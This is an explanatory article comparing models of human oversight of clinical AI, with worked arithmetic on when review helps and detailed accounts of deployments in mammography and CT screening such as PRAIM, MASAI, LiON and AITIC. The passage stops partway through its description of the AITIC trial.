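# Human oversight of AI in clinical practice: how collaboration models compare with documented deployments

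## The main collaboration models and how to compare them

Human oversight of clinical AI means that health professionals check, correct or stop AI systems that contribute to patient care. Hospitals and screening programmes use these systems to read scans, estimate which patients on a ward may deteriorate, and draft notes, summaries and replies to patients. A clinician usually steps in before the system's output affects the patient, but the stage at which this happens varies widely. A collaboration model describes who does what, and in what order, when a person and an AI system share a clinical task.

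The systems fall into two broad groups, predictive AI and generative AI. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes predictive AI as using clinical and operational data to estimate the risk of a future event, so that staff can prioritise the patients at highest risk. A typical example is an alert for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms looks for disease that is already present, but it gives a reviewer much the same task, because its output is also a score or a flag that turns out right or wrong. Generative AI extracts, summarises and communicates information, mostly as text. Its mistakes take more forms, because a paragraph that otherwise reads well can contain a wrong fact, leave one out, or include a statement that nothing in the patient's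 record supports.

Human review is the usual safeguard for both. Hussain, Iacovides, Lawton and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes*, describe the standard model of clinical decision support, in which the system makes a recommendation and the clinician decides whether to act on it. They designed alternatives, partly because they thought the standard model could weaken the clinician's involvement. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, attribute the preference for human oversight to the safety constraints, professional accountability and context-dependent judgements of clinical work. Another reason for oversight is that a model's performance can drift over time as patients, equipment or practice change, and testing before launch cannot remove every fault. Regulators have come to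 expect a human check for the risks that remain.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as an activity in which an organisation deliberately assigns named people to monitor a system and intervene when its output or use creates a risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under this definition, a clinician's presence alone does not ensure effective oversight. Overseers can miss wrong outputs or add their own errors, and a poor arrangement can make them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A well-known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it.

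### Four configurations

Poursoltan and colleagues sort clinical AI by what happens between the system's output and the patient.

| Configuration | What happens | Predictive example | Generative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | The system runs on live patient data, but the people who give care do not see its output | A sepsis model logs its risk estimates without displaying them | A system drafts replies to patient messages that no clinician sees |
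| Human-in-the-loop | A staff member reviews each output before it takes effect | A clinician assesses a deterioration alert before ordering tests or treatment | A clinician checks and edits a draft note before using it |
| Human-on-the-loop | The AI acts first, and staff review selected or escalated cases afterwards | A model starts outreach to patients under a protocol, and staff check flagged or sampled cases | A conversational system answers common questions, and staff review some of the conversations |
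| Automated use | The AI completes the task and passes only predefined exceptions to a person | A model triggers a predefined, low-risk action | A system extracts data from charts and refers the cases it cannot resolve |

The "human" in these names is a member of the health system's staff, so a patient who spots a chatbot's mistake may prevent harm but does not make the arrangement human-in-the-loop. Silent deployment involves no review of care because nothing reaches the patient. It is used to test a model locally before anyone relies on it.

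The last two rows are similar because the AI acts without prior approval in both. In human-on-the-loop use, staff review a selection of actions soon after they happen, partly to check whether the right cases are reaching them. Automated use requires the organisation to set the criteria for escalation (passing a case from the AI to a person) before it lets the system run, perhaps after a period of on-the-loop review.

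*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, sets out ten levels of automation, ranked by how much the computer does without a person. At the lowest level a person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer does it and decides whether to tell anyone. The most important step for hospitals is from level five to level six. At level five the computer carries out an action if a person approves, and at level six it announces the action and goes ahead unless the person stops it. Human-in-the-loop review stays at or below level five, whereas much on-the-loop review corresponds to level seven, where the person hears of the action only after it is done.

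Poursoltan and colleagues say that hospitals need not move through their four configurations in order, and that greater automation is not in itself the goal. They say human-in-the-loop may permanently remain the right arrangement for many applications. Placing deployments on a single scale can wrongly suggest that each one is a stage on the way to the top.

### Three modes

Strong and colleagues instead group the models by how the person and the system share the work. In the first mode, the AI is an assistant or a second reader, examining a case in addition to a first human reader. The clinician judges the patient's case, using the AI's output as one more piece of information. In the next mode, triage or task allocation, the AI's score determines which cases people read first, which get more readers, or which no person reads. Some systems hand a case to a clinician when human expertise seems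 likely to help.

The remaining mode, propose-and-verify, covers systems that write a draft or suggest a billing code for a person to check, correct and formally approve. With this approval, called sign-off, the clinician takes responsibility for the content. Strong and colleagues want researchers to keep this mode separate when comparing results, because the person's job is closer to editing than to reaching a diagnosis with the AI's help. They cite long-term fieldwork in which documentation specialists used the computer's suggested codes as a "rough draft", which they validated and corrected while remaining fully responsible for the result. Such systems may save time and make records more uniform, but they can also create checking work that is missing from time-saving figures, and the checking can become passive.

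Two uses of AI can fall in the same category under one classification and in different categories under the other. A radiologist who consults an AI's marks on a scan and a family doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter are both "in the loop", but the radiologist is judging a patient and the doctor is judging a text about a patient. Triage is harder to classify. If the AI only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, a person still reads every one. But if low-scoring scans skip the radiologist, the same product is automated for those patients and human-in-the-loop for everyone else.

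### Five questions for any deployment

A label such as "human-in-the-loop" therefore leaves out much of what decides whether a reviewer can prevent harm. Five questions fill in the rest:

1. When does the person act?
2. Which cases does the person see?
3. Does the person see the underlying evidence, or only the AI's output?
4. What happens if the person does nothing?
5. Who can stop the system?

Even when a clinician reviews the AI's answer before it can affect the patient, it matters when the clinician sees that answer. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, describes AI-first designs, which show the case and the AI's answer together, AI-follow designs, which show the AI's answer after the person has committed to a preliminary one, and request-driven designs, which show it only if the person asks. Of the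 131 interaction sequences in those articles, 67 were AI-first, 28 AI-follow and 25 request-driven. The imbalance was greater in healthcare, with 14 AI-first sequences and four AI-follow. The sequences come from research interfaces, many of them tested on people without special expertise, so the counts don't show how common each design is in hospitals. In most of these experiments, the person had no chance to form an independent view before seeing the AI's answer. An AI-follow design lets people compare the AI's answer with their own, but it adds work and may lead them to cling to their first guess.

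The choice of cases limits what review can achieve. A clinician may see every case, those above a risk threshold, a random sample, or those the system flags as uncertain. Poursoltan and colleagues mention conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that can return "I don't know" when the training data do not represent a patient well enough. This helps identify cases to escalate, but it does not send mistakes the system makes with confidence to a reviewer.

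A radiologist normally has the scan on screen beside the AI's mark and can check this evidence for anything the software missed. A doctor who signs a summary of a long record may have only the summary in view, where an omission would not be visible. Gaube and colleagues give three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant signs must be available to the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. If the interface hides the source material, the first condition fails and the reviewer's skill is of little help.

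The fourth question is what happens by default if the clinician does nothing. When a busy clinician ignores a risk alert, care usually goes on as it would have without the AI. Similarly, an unsigned draft stays unsent. But an action that the system has already started stays in effect unless the clinician intervenes. This is the old difference between levels five and six.

The last question is partly about rank. A clinician can often depart from the AI's output in a single case (an override) but has no power to switch the system off for the next patient. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight that divide these powers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers monitor aggregate results and may retrain the model or redesign the work around it, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. In their radiology example, the radiologist changes one report,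 a governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions. One person can hold roles in more than one layer, but somebody needs both the authority to intervene and a practical way to use it, and the radiologist's observations need to reach that person.

### Two standards of success

Suppose an arrangement has good answers to all five questions. Whether the oversight succeeds still depends on the comparison, and researchers use two.

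Collaboration models can be compared by two standards. One requires the clinician and the AI together to make better decisions than the AI alone, which *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls complementarity. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* uses the term more strictly, for a team that does better than either the people or the AI could separately. The other standard requires clinicians with AI to do no worse than they would unaided. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats this as the minimum anyone should expect, while *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians working alone.

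A team of a clinician and an AI can meet one standard and fail another. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, the clinician in 85% and the pair in 92%, the pair does better than the unaided clinician but worse than the AI alone. If the AI is instead right in 80% of cases, the clinician in 90% and the pair in 86%, the pair does better than the AI alone, but the clinician is less accurate with the AI than without it.

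Which comparison to use depends on the decision. A hospital considering whether to introduce a tool needs to compare it with how its clinicians perform without it. If the hospital already runs the tool and is deciding whether a person should keep reviewing every output, it needs to compare that arrangement with the AI alone. Studies often provide the first comparison but not the second. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many experiments improved on unaided people by supplying an AI that was more accurate than they were, so participants could have gained by always following it. The improvement is real, but the only reasons it leaves for involving a person are legal and ethical.

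It is harder for a clinician and AI together to outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance, but this full complementarity was uncommon. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must recognise inadequate output and decide whether to override it. Synergy, their term for full complementarity, also requires the person to leave good output alone.

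### When review improves on the AI

That last requirement matters because a reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. It is easy to overlook because people tend to think of a reviewer as someone who catches mistakes. Arithmetic shows when review corrects more errors than it introduces. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, *c* the share of noticed errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

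A case can end well in two ways. The AI is right and the reviewer leaves it alone, which happens in a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *o*) of all cases. Or the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices and corrects it, which happens in a share *edc*. So:

accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *o*) + *edc*

The AI alone has an accuracy of 1 − *e*. Subtracting this from the accuracy with review leaves *edc* − (1 − *e*)*o*. Review is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if *edc* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, which means the reviewer must correct more errors than they introduce.

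A reviewer might notice half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5), correct all the errors they notice (*c* = 1) and wrongly overturn 3% of correct outputs (*o* = 0.03). These figures are illustrative and don't come from any hospital.

| Per 1,000 cases | AI error rate of 10% | AI error rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer puts right | 50 | 10 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer overturns | 27 | about 29 |
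| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy after review | 92.3% | about 96.1% |

The reviewer behaves identically in both columns, but review raises accuracy by 2.3 percentage points with the weaker AI and lowers it by almost two with the stronger one. This reviewer breaks even at an AI error rate of about 5.7%. Below that rate, better detection may not be enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. At an error rate of 2%, even a reviewer who corrected every error would reach only about 97.1% accuracy, compared with 98% for the AI alone. Matching the AI would require fewer wrong overrides. If the reviewer still noticed half the errors, *o* would have to fall to about 1%.

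Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same condition in a more general way. They distinguish four outcomes by whether the AI's recommendation is right or wrong and whether the person adheres to it or overrides it. Final accuracy is the sum of correct adherence and correct overrides, so the person improves on the AI only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. They consider decisions with two options, where rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one, so *c* is 1. Many clinical outputs have more than two options, and a doctor who sees that a suggested dose is wrong may choose another wrong dose.

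Their analysis also covers the reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad. This reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so *d* equals *o*, and on average can never beat an AI that is better than chance. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the reviewer follows 70% of its recommendations at random, the expected accuracy is 58%. Frequent overrides also reduce accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who overrides more than a fifth of its outputs will be less accurate than the AI, because fewer than half of those overrides can be correct.

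The overall rate of agreement therefore reveals very little about the quality of review. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. In the formula, a low *d* indicates over-reliance and a high *o* indicates under-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. In one of its experimental tasks, explanations written by a language model were associated with high agreement when the AI was right and the lowest rate of recovery when it was wrong. Showing the AI's predicted probabilities was associated with the highest recovery. These differences were not statistically significant, but a single accuracy score would have hidden the possibility of a difference.

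These quantities are hard to observe in live care because a hospital's logs record how often clinicians edit or override the AI, but not who was right. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that clinicians may edit a draft lightly because the model was accurate or because they read it inattentively. The human's answer can't be assumed correct either. In a study they cite, generative AI extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors. Someone has to adjudicate the disagreements and also check a sample of agreements, since the human and the AI can agree on a wrong answer.

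A hospital also cannot assume that *d* and *o* stay fixed when it changes the system. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate automation and too little on less accurate automation. A more accurate AI may therefore reduce both wrong overrides and the share of errors that anyone notices. When staff review only a sample of cases after the AI has acted, *d* includes the chance that a bad case enters the sample, and *c* depends on whether there is still time to correct the error.

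Finally, accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some clinical mistakes do more harm than others. In the right-hand column of the table, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and introduces about 29, so review would still be worthwhile if each correction mattered at least three times as much as each new error. If the 10 were missed cancers and the 29 were unnecessary follow-up scans, few clinicians would want to give up the review. If the review instead prevented 10 unnecessary scans and caused 29 missed cancers, the harm would be far greater than a two-point fall in accuracy suggests.

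## AI as a second reader that checks the clinician

When AI works as a second reader, a clinician assesses a case, the software analyses the same case, and a disagreement prompts another look. The software helps only if it flags something the clinician missed and whoever looks again recognises it.

In imaging, AI-follow and AI-first designs have other names. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls software "second-reader" if its results appear after the radiologist's own reading, and "concurrent-reader" if they are on screen from the start. Other products show a result only if it contradicts the radiologist. This avoids an extra check when they agree, but radiologists may come to treat the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

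### PRAIM: a safety net in German breast screening

Germany's mammography screening programme already has a human second reader, as two radiologists independently read each woman's four mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and the woman returns for further tests if the suspicion remains. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), added AI to this routine without replacing either radiologist.

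Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women. Of these, 260,739 had AI-supported reading, meaning at least one of their two radiologists filed the report from the AI-supported viewer. Both did so for 107,769 women, and only one did for the other 152,970. The comparison group was 201,079 women whose radiologists both worked without AI support, after excluding cancelled examinations and missing outcomes.

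The software, Vara MG, scores how suspicious each examination looks and uses the scores in two ways. One set of models, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, attaches a "normal" label to the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total, and radiologists see this label in their worklist before they open the images. Another set, tuned to avoid false alarms, selects the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". The radiologist first reads these images without a prompt. If the radiologist judges them unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining examinations, nearly 40%, get neither. PRAIM therefore tested AI input both before and after the radiologist's judgement.

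| Safety net in the AI-supported group | Examinations | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-supported examinations | 260,739 | |
| Score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown after an "unsuspicious" reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted by the radiologist | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Breast cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

An alert appeared about once in every 117 examinations, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI-supported group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have independently sent some of the same scans to the consensus conference.

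After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A recalled woman was more likely to have cancer if AI had supported the reading (17.9% against 14.9%).

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. The rate of this condition rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. Ductal carcinoma in situ may never become dangerous, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis. A fall in interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one, would be better evidence of benefit,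 but PRAIM had not yet followed the women long enough to measure it. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI triage, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

### How radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not randomise the women, so each radiologist chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer or the site's existing software. Because the "normal" label was already visible in the worklist, some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations labelled normal, then switched to the existing software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images together, and because annotations made in one program did not display properly in the other during consensus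 conferences.

This habit left the comparison group with more of the difficult cases and more of the cancers, so a simple comparison of detection rates would have made the AI look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the problem from feedback sessions with users, ran simulations to find a method that could correct for it, and changed their analysis plan.

The researchers first estimated the probability *p* that an examination would have AI support, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had labelled it normal. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each AI-supported examination a weight of 1 − *p* and each comparison examination a weight of *p*. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 examinations labelled normal, those 90 count for 0.1 each and the other 10 for 0.9 each, so both groups have a total weight of 9. A pair that used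 it for 50 of 100 contributes a weight of 25 to each group. Radiologists who often worked both with and without the AI therefore affect the result much more than those who nearly always or hardly ever used it.

The adjustment made a large difference. In the raw data, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a gap of about 8%, and recall was clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Recall was probably higher because radiologists who recall many women used the AI more often. Sorting easy cases into the AI viewer can't explain the difference, since easy cases lead to fewer recalls.

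Several checks support the adjusted figures. Accounting for age, breast density and screening round left the detection result unchanged, and adjusting for individual radiologists gave an increase of 19.0%. The researchers also ran the analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check could not rule out a modest remaining bias. PRAIM is strong evidence from routine care that this kind of support can raise detection, but the size of the gain is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

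Before the AI's predictions were switched on, radiologists completed the standard medical device onboarding, which covered how to interpret the labels and alerts. Vara then monitored the predictions live. Such monitoring can reveal a sudden change in how many examinations the software labels normal, but not whether a radiologist was right to reject an alert. Establishing that may take years of follow-up. Vara updated the software ten times and the AI models three times during the study, so the results cover a series of versions.

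### Missed liver tumours and brain haemorrhages

A hospital in Shenyang, China, separated human and AI reading more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, tested a system called LiON on contrast-enhanced CT scans from 10,333 patients in routine care. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), describes the procedure. Radiologists wrote and checked their report as usual, without AI. The software processed the day's scans and delivered its results the next day. A dedicated senior radiologist then reviewed every disagreement and passed difficult cases to a panel of specialists.

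Zhang and colleagues report that this process found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant, and led to 37 amended reports and 22 referrals to the specialist panel. Zhao's *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊* (2026) describes one of the patients, a 65-year-old who had previously had bladder cancer. Blood tests were normal and the first report mentioned only calcification in the liver, but the AI identified a metastasis, and the doctors amended the report and recommended chemotherapy. News accounts disagree about how often treatment changed. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) implies that it changed for all 15 patients, whereas Caixin's *解药｜如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* (2026) reports that it changed immediately for four. Zhang and colleagues mention changes only in "a subset of patients", which fits Caixin's figure better.

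The trial had no comparison group, but its reading order partly makes up for that. The human report was complete before the AI result arrived, so the 15 malignancies were ones the usual process had missed. The trial can't show whether radiologists read less carefully because they knew a check would follow, or whether the patients lived longer. It found only about one missed malignancy per 690 patients. The disagreement review could not catch a tumour that both the radiologists and the AI overlooked.

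A next-day check would be too late for many patients with bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage), so hospitals tend to show the AI's results immediately. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a prospective single-centre study of 9,954 head CT scans, in which a pop-up widget told radiologists when the AI had detected a bleed. Reports came no faster with the widget. Accuracy was above 99% with or without it, and sensitivity (the share of bleeds detected) was 98.6% in one condition and 98.9% in the other, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*. The researchers suggested that the widget may have slowed radiologists down because it sat outside their worklist. Aidoc, the vendor, objected that results from one centre may not generalise, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage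 system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

These deployments cannot establish whether AI works better when it appears after the radiologist's judgement. They differed in disease, software and the radiologists' starting performance as well as in reading order, and none of them assigned the order randomly. At the haemorrhage centre, radiologists working alone missed so few bleeds that no order could have helped much. Strong and colleagues do, however, cite a study in which haemorrhage software performed best as a second reader.

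The benefit also depends on whether a department already has a human second reader. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 head scans, the algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of them. The AI therefore added only eight bleeds to what double reading found, compared with 24 for single reading.

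### False prompts

Even a fairly accurate system can raise mostly false alarms when it checks competent people. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three haemorrhage tools after more than 15 months of routine use. One of them detected 264 of 283 bleeds and wrongly flagged 60 of 788 normal scans. About 81% of its flags were correct, but 26% of the scans in that sample showed a bleed. If only 5% of scans showed one, the same tool would correctly flag about 47 scans per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 72.

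The ratio is far worse if prompts appear only when the radiologist has found nothing. If the radiologist finds 49 of the 50 bleeds in those 1,000 scans and correctly clears all the normal ones, the tool can offer at most one useful prompt and roughly 72 false ones. This is why a safety net needs a much stricter threshold than a tool that reads alone, and why PRAIM's safety net applied to only 1.5% of examinations.

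Hospital data show the same problem. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation* reports an audit at a trauma centre in which haemorrhage software flagged 20 scans that radiologists had reported as negative. The radiologists had missed a haemorrhage in two of them. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI output with existing reports for 650 examinations and found at least one discrepancy in 546, though many concerned only a nodule's size or location. The adjudicating radiologist sided with the original report in all but two. Reviewing 546 examinations to correct two reports would be a poor use of a specialist's time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study in which a false alarm for haemorrhage added a median of 74 seconds to the reading time.

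### Correct prompts that people dismiss

Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The follow-up results are not yet available, so it is not known how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective British study, had the follow-up that PRAIM lacked. It replaced the second human reader with AI on old mammograms from 50,000 women, so no decision in the study affected a patient. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, two of the study's 22 readers arbitrated. The AI, the first reader or both flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screens, but only 8.8% remained flagged after arbitration. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, 80 of them for cancers that doctors had found only later, between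 screens or at the next round.

Many of those decisions were more reasonable than the total suggests. Experts had annotated the tumour's position for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. The AI was right that these women had cancer, but an arbitrator who examined the marked area would have found nothing there. For another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. These are the clearest missed opportunities. Arbitration also removed many false alarms, raising specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the process correctly cleared) from 88.2% to 96.8%. Replacing a reader cut human readings by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other.

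In a laboratory experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers also dismissed some correct AI findings, although they overturned wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones.

### Less attention to cases labelled normal

PRAIM's "normal" label carries the opposite risk, because it may encourage radiologists to look less closely. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with the label, 30 seconds for those with no label or alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. Examinations labelled normal are also easier, so a shorter reading may be sensible. Reading times from the comparison group would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers could not measure them.

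The cancer counts are mixed evidence on whether radiologists paid less attention to examinations that the AI classed as normal. Among these examinations, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 AI-supported readings (about 13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 comparison readings (about 23 per 100,000). At the higher rate, the AI-supported group would have had about 16 more cancers, far fewer than the 204 associated with the safety net. However, radiologists sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference in both groups, which does not suggest that they accepted the AI's classification without checking. Some may also have noticed something suspicious and switched to the other viewer to file the report, which would have moved cancers into the comparison group. The counts are small and unadjusted, so reduced attention is possible but not established.

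Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a workflow in which no radiologist read the examinations labelled normal, which would have made the AI a triage system instead of a second reader. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group and recall 15.0% lower, with 56.7% fewer readings.

### The five questions for PRAIM

1. **When does the person act?** The radiologist judges the images before any safety-net alert but after seeing whether the AI has labelled them normal. No AI output leads to a recall without human agreement.
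2. **Which cases does the person see?** Two radiologists read every examination, including those labelled normal.
3. **Does the person see the underlying evidence?** Yes. The radiologist has all four mammograms on screen, and the alert marks the region to re-examine.
4. **What happens if the person does nothing?** An alert changes nothing unless the radiologist accepts it. If the radiologist rejects it, the "unsuspicious" reading stands, and the other radiologist's independent reading is the remaining check.
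5. **Who can stop the system?** Any radiologist could avoid the AI for a given examination by using the other viewer, and many did. Vara monitored the predictions and could update the models. Eisemann and colleagues do not name anyone at the screening sites with the authority to suspend the software for all patients.

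## AI triage that decides which cases people read

Two radiologists read every examination in PRAIM, however low its AI score. In triage, the hospital or screening programme sets a threshold for the score and handles cases above it differently from cases below it.

If the threshold changes only the reading order, people still read every case, though patients at the back of the queue may wait longer. If low-scoring cases get one reader instead of two, a person still looks at every image, but no independent second reader can catch the first reader's mistakes. If low-scoring cases get no reader, those patients receive the software's result even when it is wrong.

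The threshold can determine whether anyone sees an abnormality. RSNA's *Using AI to exclude pathology on X-rays* describes a chest X-ray of a 64-year-old man with a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein. The software cleared the image when researchers set it to catch 98% of abnormal X-rays, but flagged it when they set it to catch 99%. The original radiology report had also called the image unremarkable. A more cautious setting saves less work because the software sends more normal images to people. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with sensitivity above 99% but specificity of only 28% to 67%, so radiologists would still read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays.

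### Reading order

Reading a case sooner helps the patient only if the next step in care also comes sooner. A Californian project sped up both the reading and the follow-up. UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026) explains that women with abnormal mammograms often wait weeks to find out whether they have cancer. The project offered women with high AI scores imaging, evaluation and sometimes a biopsy in a single day. According to HealthDay's *AI risk stratification can ID high-risk women from screening mammograms*, 100 women consented to the faster route, 94 had their mammograms read immediately and 26 had further tests the same day. The time to a biopsy was 87% shorter than for controls. Doctors found cancer at a rate of 60 per 1,000 in the expedited group and 2.3 per 1,000 among women not rated high-risk, so the software was prioritising women who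 were more likely to have cancer.

LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that used AI to prioritise chest X-rays in the lung cancer pathway, was less encouraging. OncoBriefs (2026), a brief online summary, quotes the trial's researchers as advising against worklist prioritisation in this setting. They would prefer an AI flag to trigger the next steps automatically, such as booking a CT scan.

### One reader or two: MASAI

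The best evidence on removing a second reader comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

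The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the total numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| MASAI outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
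| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, in this case a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI-supported screening (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). AI-supported screening passed narrowly, and the 12% fall could be due to chance.

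The difference in sensitivity is statistically firmer. Sensitivity in MASAI is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. The published figures imply about 338 screen-detected cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers within two years, so some may be earlier diagnoses and others overdiagnoses. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is evidence against the extra cancers all being harmless.

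In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% less screen reading, or about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two. With at least one reader for every woman, the largest possible reduction is 50%. The trial cannot show whether triage alone would have been safe, because the radiologists who read alone also had the software's marks. Dropping the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, and the marks may have more than made up for them.

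Gommers, quoted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, says the results do not support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A programme with less experienced readers would take a bigger risk by letting them read alone. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

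### No reader for low scores: AITIC

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the step that PRAIM had only simulated. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports its results for 31,301 women included between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI strategy, Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial's registration entry, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists breast implants and symptoms of cancer as exclusion criteria.

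The trial applied both strategies in parallel to every woman's examination. Two radiologists working without AI continued to read all the examinations, including those the AI strategy classed as normal. If the software missed a cancer that these radiologists noticed, the woman still got her diagnosis.

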